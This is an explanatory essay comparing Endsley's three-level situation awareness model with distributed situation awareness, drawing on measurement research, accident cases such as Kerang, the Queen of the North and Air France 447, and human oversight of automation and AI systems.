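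The reply's defence is poor because it repeats the figure of .46 without addressing the objection to how Endsley calculated it, although it cites the paper that makes the objection. Still, a mean correlation of .26 doesn't make SA an invalid idea, since knowing what is going on can be necessary for a task without separating good performers from bad ones. If every pilot in a study knows the altitude, that knowledge can't explain why some of them flew better. But supporters can use this explanation to excuse any weak result unless they say in advance where SA should predict performance and where it shouldn't.

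Recent work on measurement is more favourable to Endsley. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews, identified 38 tools and recommended SAGAT as the best current practice, provided that researchers follow the published procedure. The paper acknowledges that the evidence for SAGAT's validity came from two reviews by Endsley herself, although these drew on more than 200 studies by many researchers. Evidence on reliability was thin and inconsistent. The paper also notes that researchers often check other tools against SAGAT, or against the three-level theory behind it, which gives SAGAT an advantage.

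Practice falls well short of this recommendation. Green and colleagues at the US Institute for Defense Analyses found that measurement of SA in the final tests of military systems was inconsistent and rarely objective.

### What would a fair test look like?

No published study appears to have tested both models on the same task and against the same outcome. *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, compared three measures, including a freeze-probe method and a self-rating, but did not test whether the state of the whole system predicts success better than the knowledge of its members. The 2026 review found few tools for measuring the SA of a system, and most of the work it located modelled SA instead of measuring it.

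A proper test would need many teams doing the same simulated job, such as a rescue at sea. Before it began, the researchers would list what each person needs to know, which would give them the SAGAT questions. They would also list which information has to reach which person or device, and by when, to fix the criteria for the DSA score in advance. People who had seen neither set of scores would judge the rescue. The researchers could then check which score predicted the outcome better, and whether the two together predicted it better than either alone. Some teams would have to run without freezes, because stopping the simulation to ask the SAGAT questions interrupts the communication that a DSA researcher wants to record.

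In half of the runs, the shared display should fail partway through. If Stanton's group is right about Walker's experiment, teams that leave information on the display will do well while it works, whatever their SAGAT scores. If SAGAT's defenders are right, the same teams will struggle after it fails, and both groups could easily be right. The researchers should also count the messages each team sends, because if the count predicts success as well as the DSA score does, there is little reason to draw the network.

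## What does the disagreement mean for people who oversee automation?

Accident investigators and lawyers also use the term situation awareness, usually after a fatal accident. A finding that an operator "lost situation awareness" can end a career or help start a prosecution. In a 2015 exchange on this issue in the journal *Cognition, Technology & Work*, Sidney Dekker attacked the concept, Endsley defended it, and Salmon, Walker and Stanton offered distributed situation awareness (DSA) as a solution.

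### "Loss of situation awareness" as an accusation

Joost de Winter suggested in 2014 that concepts like SA are "operational", meaning that researchers can use them without claiming that they represent anything real. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, replied that people outside the laboratory treat SA as real and its loss as a cause of accidents. He wrote that 85% of the reports Australia's transport safety bureau produced in 1996 mentioned a loss of SA. He also cited a coroner's verdict that an American jet crew had lost "situational awareness" when they bombed the wrong village in Afghanistan in 2007, killing three British soldiers.

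Dekker thought such explanations were circular, a complaint he credited to John Flach. The operator is said to have lost SA through complacency, and the evidence of complacency is that the operator lost SA. Dekker described a loss of SA as only the gap between "what you knew then versus what I know now". Anyone can find such a gap after an accident, and a court may then treat it as a breach of the operator's duty of care.

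To show how this might happen, Dekker imagined a lawyer questioning a doctor whose patient has died. The lawyer quotes a medical journal as saying that good care requires accurate SA, and the doctor agrees. The lawyer then asks whether the doctor knew that the same combination of drugs had caused this patient problems 18 years earlier, in another state. The doctor says no, and the lawyer ends the questioning. The quoted sentence is real and opens a 2013 article on anaesthesia. SA Technologies lists Endsley among the article's authors.

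*Situation awareness: Valid or fallacious?* (2015), by the journal's editors, Oliver Carsten and Frédéric Vanderhaegen, reports that Endsley's reply defended SA as a valid and distinct concept that helps people work out how to improve a system's design. She denied that using it implies blaming the operator, and her own work supports her on this, since much of it is about design. But Dekker's complaint was about how other people use the term, so Endsley's intentions don't resolve it.

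### The truck at Kerang and the ferry at Gil Island

Salmon, Walker and Stanton agreed with most of Dekker's criticism but thought it applied only to SA as a property of individuals. In *Broken components versus broken systems* they argued that the system loses SA, and that investigators should start with the system and work inwards to the individual only if necessary.

Their example was a 2007 collision near Kerang in Victoria, Australia. A truck driver drove onto a level crossing as a passenger train approached. Eleven train passengers died, and 15 other people were injured, including the truck driver. Official investigators concluded that the train, the truck, the road and rail infrastructure and the warning devices had not contributed to the collision, and that the driver had failed to respond to the warnings in time for reasons they could not determine. Prosecutors charged him with culpable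 driving causing death, and a jury acquitted him.

Salmon and his colleagues found many other factors. The driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train. He checked the flashing lights but did not perceive that they were flashing, and physical features at the site hid the train. Word of earlier near misses at the crossing had not spread through the rail system, and a risk assessment tool had rated the crossing too low a priority to get full barriers soon.

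This account is much more useful than "the driver failed to look". The paper's criticism of the rail industry's response is harder to follow. The industry added boom gates, brighter lights, rumble strips and advance warning signs, which the paper dismisses as an attempt to "fix" the driver. Yet the paper also counts the delay in fitting full barriers among the system's failures. A boom gate gets information about the train to the driver even if he doesn't notice a light, which is what a DSA analyst should want.

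Dekker also mentioned a criminal case in which the prosecution said an operator had "lost situation awareness" in an accident that killed two people. He did not name the case there, but it appears to be that of Karl-Heinz Lilgert, which he cited by name elsewhere that year. Lilgert was the fourth officer of a Canadian ferry, the *Queen of the North*, and was in charge of the bridge on the night of 22 March 2006. The ship missed a turn, continued on autopilot for about 14 minutes and hit Gil Island. Two of the 101 people on board died. A jury convicted Lilgert of criminal negligence causing death, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. He lost his appeal, and the Supreme Court of Canada (2015) refused to hear another.

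The case supports Dekker less than it first seems to. To convict Lilgert, the jury had to find a marked and substantial departure from how a reasonable person would have behaved, and being unaware of the island was not enough. Lilgert testified that he had ordered the course change. The judge told the jurors to acquit him if they believed that, and they evidently did not. The offence doesn't depend on the language of SA, though prosecutors may well have found that language convenient.

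A DSA researcher would also find plenty to study on that bridge. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, in *Marine Investigation Report M06W0052*, found that the electronic chart could have warned the crew in several ways, all of which were unavailable:

- Lilgert had dimmed the screen so far that nobody could read it, because officers found it too bright at night.
- Someone had switched off the alarm for leaving the planned course, around the time of a refit.
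- The alarm for nearby dangers did not work with the type of chart on display.
- The software's settings silenced every alarm.

The ferry company had no policy on how to set up the chart's safety features, and the password that protected the settings was common knowledge. But the Transportation Safety Board of Canada also found that the two people on the bridge had not kept an effective lookout, plotted the ship's position frequently or checked the course after the turn. It wrote of a "loss of situational awareness by the bridge team" and traced it partly to slack practices on board. The Board used the phrase that Dekker objects to, but it still considered causes well beyond one person's thinking.

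### Does it help to say that the system lost awareness?

Salmon, Walker and Stanton say that their view removes the circularity. In their version, the system lost SA because SA is an emergent property of sociotechnical systems, and we know it is emergent because it can't be reduced to individual cognition.

This doesn't answer the question, because emergence is a claim about what sort of property SA is, and it would be just as true of a crossing where every driver stopped in time. If the crash is the only evidence that the system lost SA, the explanation is still circular. Evidence independent of the outcome, such as an unreported near miss or a record that someone had silenced an alarm, removes the circularity. There is evidence of that kind for Kerang, and it would be good evidence whether the loss was attributed to the driver or to the system.

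Blame is harder to assign if systems lose SA and individuals don't. The truck driver and Lilgert would then be in the same position, since each was part of a system that failed to get a warning to him. Most people would want to distinguish a driver who checked the lights from an officer who didn't check his ship's position for 14 minutes. That requires looking at them as individuals and asking what each could have noticed and what his job required him to check.

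Stanton and his colleagues rewrote Dekker's courtroom scene to show how their view would change it. In their version, the doctor testifies that the information was somewhere in the system but never arrived. The lawyer then calls 14 more witnesses together, including the designer, the trainer and the chief executive, and asks the jury what lessons there are for the future. This would make a good inquiry, but a criminal jury has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty. If 14 people share a failure, each may have done too little wrong to be convicted.

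Someone can still be held responsible when an inquiry looks beyond the operator. On 21 May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter over flight 447, which stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. The companies had blamed pilot error, as Arab News reported in *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). The judges held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Both said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

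A lower court had cleared Airbus and Air France in 2023. It found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, as Claims Journal noted in *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Proving such a link is the usual difficulty with holding organisations to account, because their mistakes happen years before the accident and other people's actions come in between. The appeal verdict doesn't apply DSA either, because "solely" leaves no share of responsibility for the crew, whom a DSA analyst would include.

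### Reliable automation and unprepared supervisors

Flight 447 is also a case of people having to take over from a machine at short notice. Endsley and others call the difficulty of doing this the out-of-the-loop problem. Pilots who fly by hand keep up with what the aircraft is doing because they feel it respond to each movement. They get less of that feedback when watching an autopilot, and their attention drifts when nothing happens for hours. If the autopilot then disconnects, they have to work out the state of the aircraft before they can do anything useful, and their skills may be rusty.

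In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley described what she calls an automation conundrum. People stay alert when they oversee automation that often fails. As designers add more autonomy to a system and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it have lower situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over when they need to.

More reliable automation can be safer even if its supervisor becomes worse at catching failures. Suppose one system fails 100 times in 10,000 hours and its supervisor catches 90 of the failures, so 10 get through. A better system fails once in the same period, but its supervisor has stopped expecting trouble and has only an even chance of catching the failure. An average of 0.5 failures then get through, which is 20 times fewer. But the supervisor now catches 50% of failures instead of 90%, so a company that justifies its system by saying that a person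 is watching should not assume that the person is as effective a backup as before.

The conundrum concerns what the supervisor knows. In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure?*, a 2016 analysis of flight 447, Salmon, Walker and Stanton examined the information the equipment gave the crew. They worked from the official French investigation and a translated transcript of the cockpit recording, and drew a network of the information in use in each of three phases. Beside each network they listed "missing" concepts, which were pieces of information the investigators thought the crew or the cockpit systems should have had.

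After the airspeed readings failed, an alarm alerted the crew that the autopilot had disconnected, but nothing explained why. A central display is supposed to list faults and their procedures, but at first it showed no sign of a speed problem, then it showed a confusing series of messages, and it never showed the relevant procedure. The aircraft had also changed to a control mode in which its computers no longer prevented a stall, and the pilots may not have realised this. The pilot flying held his sidestick back, which the other pilot could not easily see in that type of aircraft. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected.

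Salmon and colleagues sorted these failures into four types. A transaction can be absent, like the missing reason for the disconnection, or inappropriate, like the false airspeeds. It can be incomplete, as when the pilots told the captain only part of what had happened, or misunderstood, like the stall warning, which sounded 75 times. The researchers recommended that pilots state their control inputs aloud and that the cockpit also convey them, for example through feedback in the other sidestick.

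Their list is useful to a designer, but it has limits, several of which the authors acknowledge. Nobody involved in the flight or the investigation checked the networks. A third analyst who repeated the coding agreed with the first two on 91% of the concepts present but only 75% of the missing ones, which matter most to the argument. The missing concepts also come from what investigators decided, after the crash, that the crew should have known. This is the same hindsight Dekker complained about, although it now covers the equipment as well as the pilots.

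The paper also moves between two conclusions. The first is that it is inappropriate to point to a loss of awareness by the crew only, which its evidence supports and Endsley could accept. The second, stronger conclusion is that systems lose SA and the individuals in them do not. The stall warning is a problem for this second claim because it was loud, correct and repeated, and the crew apparently did not grasp what it meant. "Misunderstood transaction" is a fair label, but explaining the misunderstanding means asking what the pilots believed and why a warning that contradicted their belief didn't change it, which are questions about comprehension, Endsley's second level.

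### A warning that nobody sees

Suppose software controls the cooling of a tank in a chemical plant, and one supervisor oversees it. At 2:10 two temperature sensors begin to give different readings. The software logs a warning and keeps using the faulty sensor. The supervisor's main screen still shows green. By 2:40 the tank is dangerously hot.

| | Three-level model | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | The supervisor did not know that a sensor was unreliable | The warning went into the log and no further |
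| What to measure | Supervisors' answers to questions in a simulated shift | Which warnings reach someone or something able to act, and how quickly |
| What to change | The screen, the supervisor's tasks and training | The route from the software to the supervisor, the maintenance staff or an automatic shutdown |
| Who makes the repair | Display designers and trainers | Whoever sets the alarm rules, with the software supplier and the maintenance department |

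With SAGAT, researchers would stop the simulation at 2:20 and ask the supervisor which readings they trust and how hot the tank will be in 20 minutes. They could then redesign the screen and see whether the answers improve. A DSA researcher would interview staff and go through old logs, and might find a problem that SAGAT wouldn't reveal. For example, the software may have recorded the same warning 40 times that year while the maintenance department and the control room each assumed the other was reading the log.

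Now suppose the plant sends the warning straight to a technician, who replaces the sensor in ten minutes. The DSA researcher may be satisfied, since the information reached the right agent in time. The supervisor doesn't know about the warning and would still get the SAGAT question wrong. Whether that matters depends on the supervisor's job. A supervisor who may have to run the cooling by hand at 2:15 needs to know which sensor to ignore, but one who only authorises shutdowns might not.

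Each method can also reveal a mistake that a manager might make by using only the other. After reading the DSA analysis, a manager might send every logged warning to the supervisor so that no transaction is missing. The supervisor would then face a screen full of messages, rather like the crew of flight 447, and SAGAT scores could show that the supervisor understands less than before. A manager who relies on SAGAT alone might keep improving the screen when the simplest fix is to make the software stop using a sensor it has flagged.

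Neither model determines who must pay for a repair or answer for a delay. The company has to assign those responsibilities, preferably by naming one person to decide where each warning goes and check that it arrives. The ferry company had not settled this for the chart alarms on the *Queen of the North*, so each officer could set them as he liked.

### Automated cars and AI teammates

Both sides have extended their models to machines that make more of the decisions. Salmon and Plant (2022), in *Distributed situation awareness*, an article on Stanton's contribution to the field, argue that there is a pressing need to consider the SA of advanced technologies. Their two examples are automated vehicles and the COVID-19 pandemic, and they use the pandemic to extend SA to whole societies and even the world. They conclude that advances such as artificial intelligence make Stanton's model more relevant.

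The case for analysing the driver and the automation together is strongest for cars. If an automated car fails to recognise a stationary lorry, testing the driver's awareness would show whether the driver was ready to brake, but designers also need to know what the car has to detect, and what it has to pass on to the driver and when. A pandemic is much harder to analyse this way because it is difficult even to list who needed to know what, and by when.

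Endsley's work on cars includes a 2017 study of driving a Tesla Model S and a 2020 chapter on maintaining SA in future autonomous vehicles. Her slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation* deal more generally with people who work alongside autonomous systems. In them, she lists what teammates need to know about each other, including goals, assigned tasks, plans, current status, ability to do those tasks, and what each will do next. She uses this list to work out what the interface has to show. She also calls for shared SA in operations that combine crewed and uncrewed vehicles.

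In practice this brings Endsley close to her opponents, because a list of what a person and a machine must know about each other is also a list of the transactions that must take place between them.

Endsley's list also suggests a way to test the supervisor of an AI system. An insurer, for example, might have an employee oversee an AI system that approves or rejects claims. Researchers could use SAGAT to ask the employee what the system is doing, which kinds of claim it handles badly and what it will decide about the next five, and then compare the predictions with its decisions. An employee who predicts no better than a stranger is unlikely to notice a wrong decision. To find out whether noticing would make a difference, the researchers would have to follow an objection through the company and see whether anyone stops the payment.
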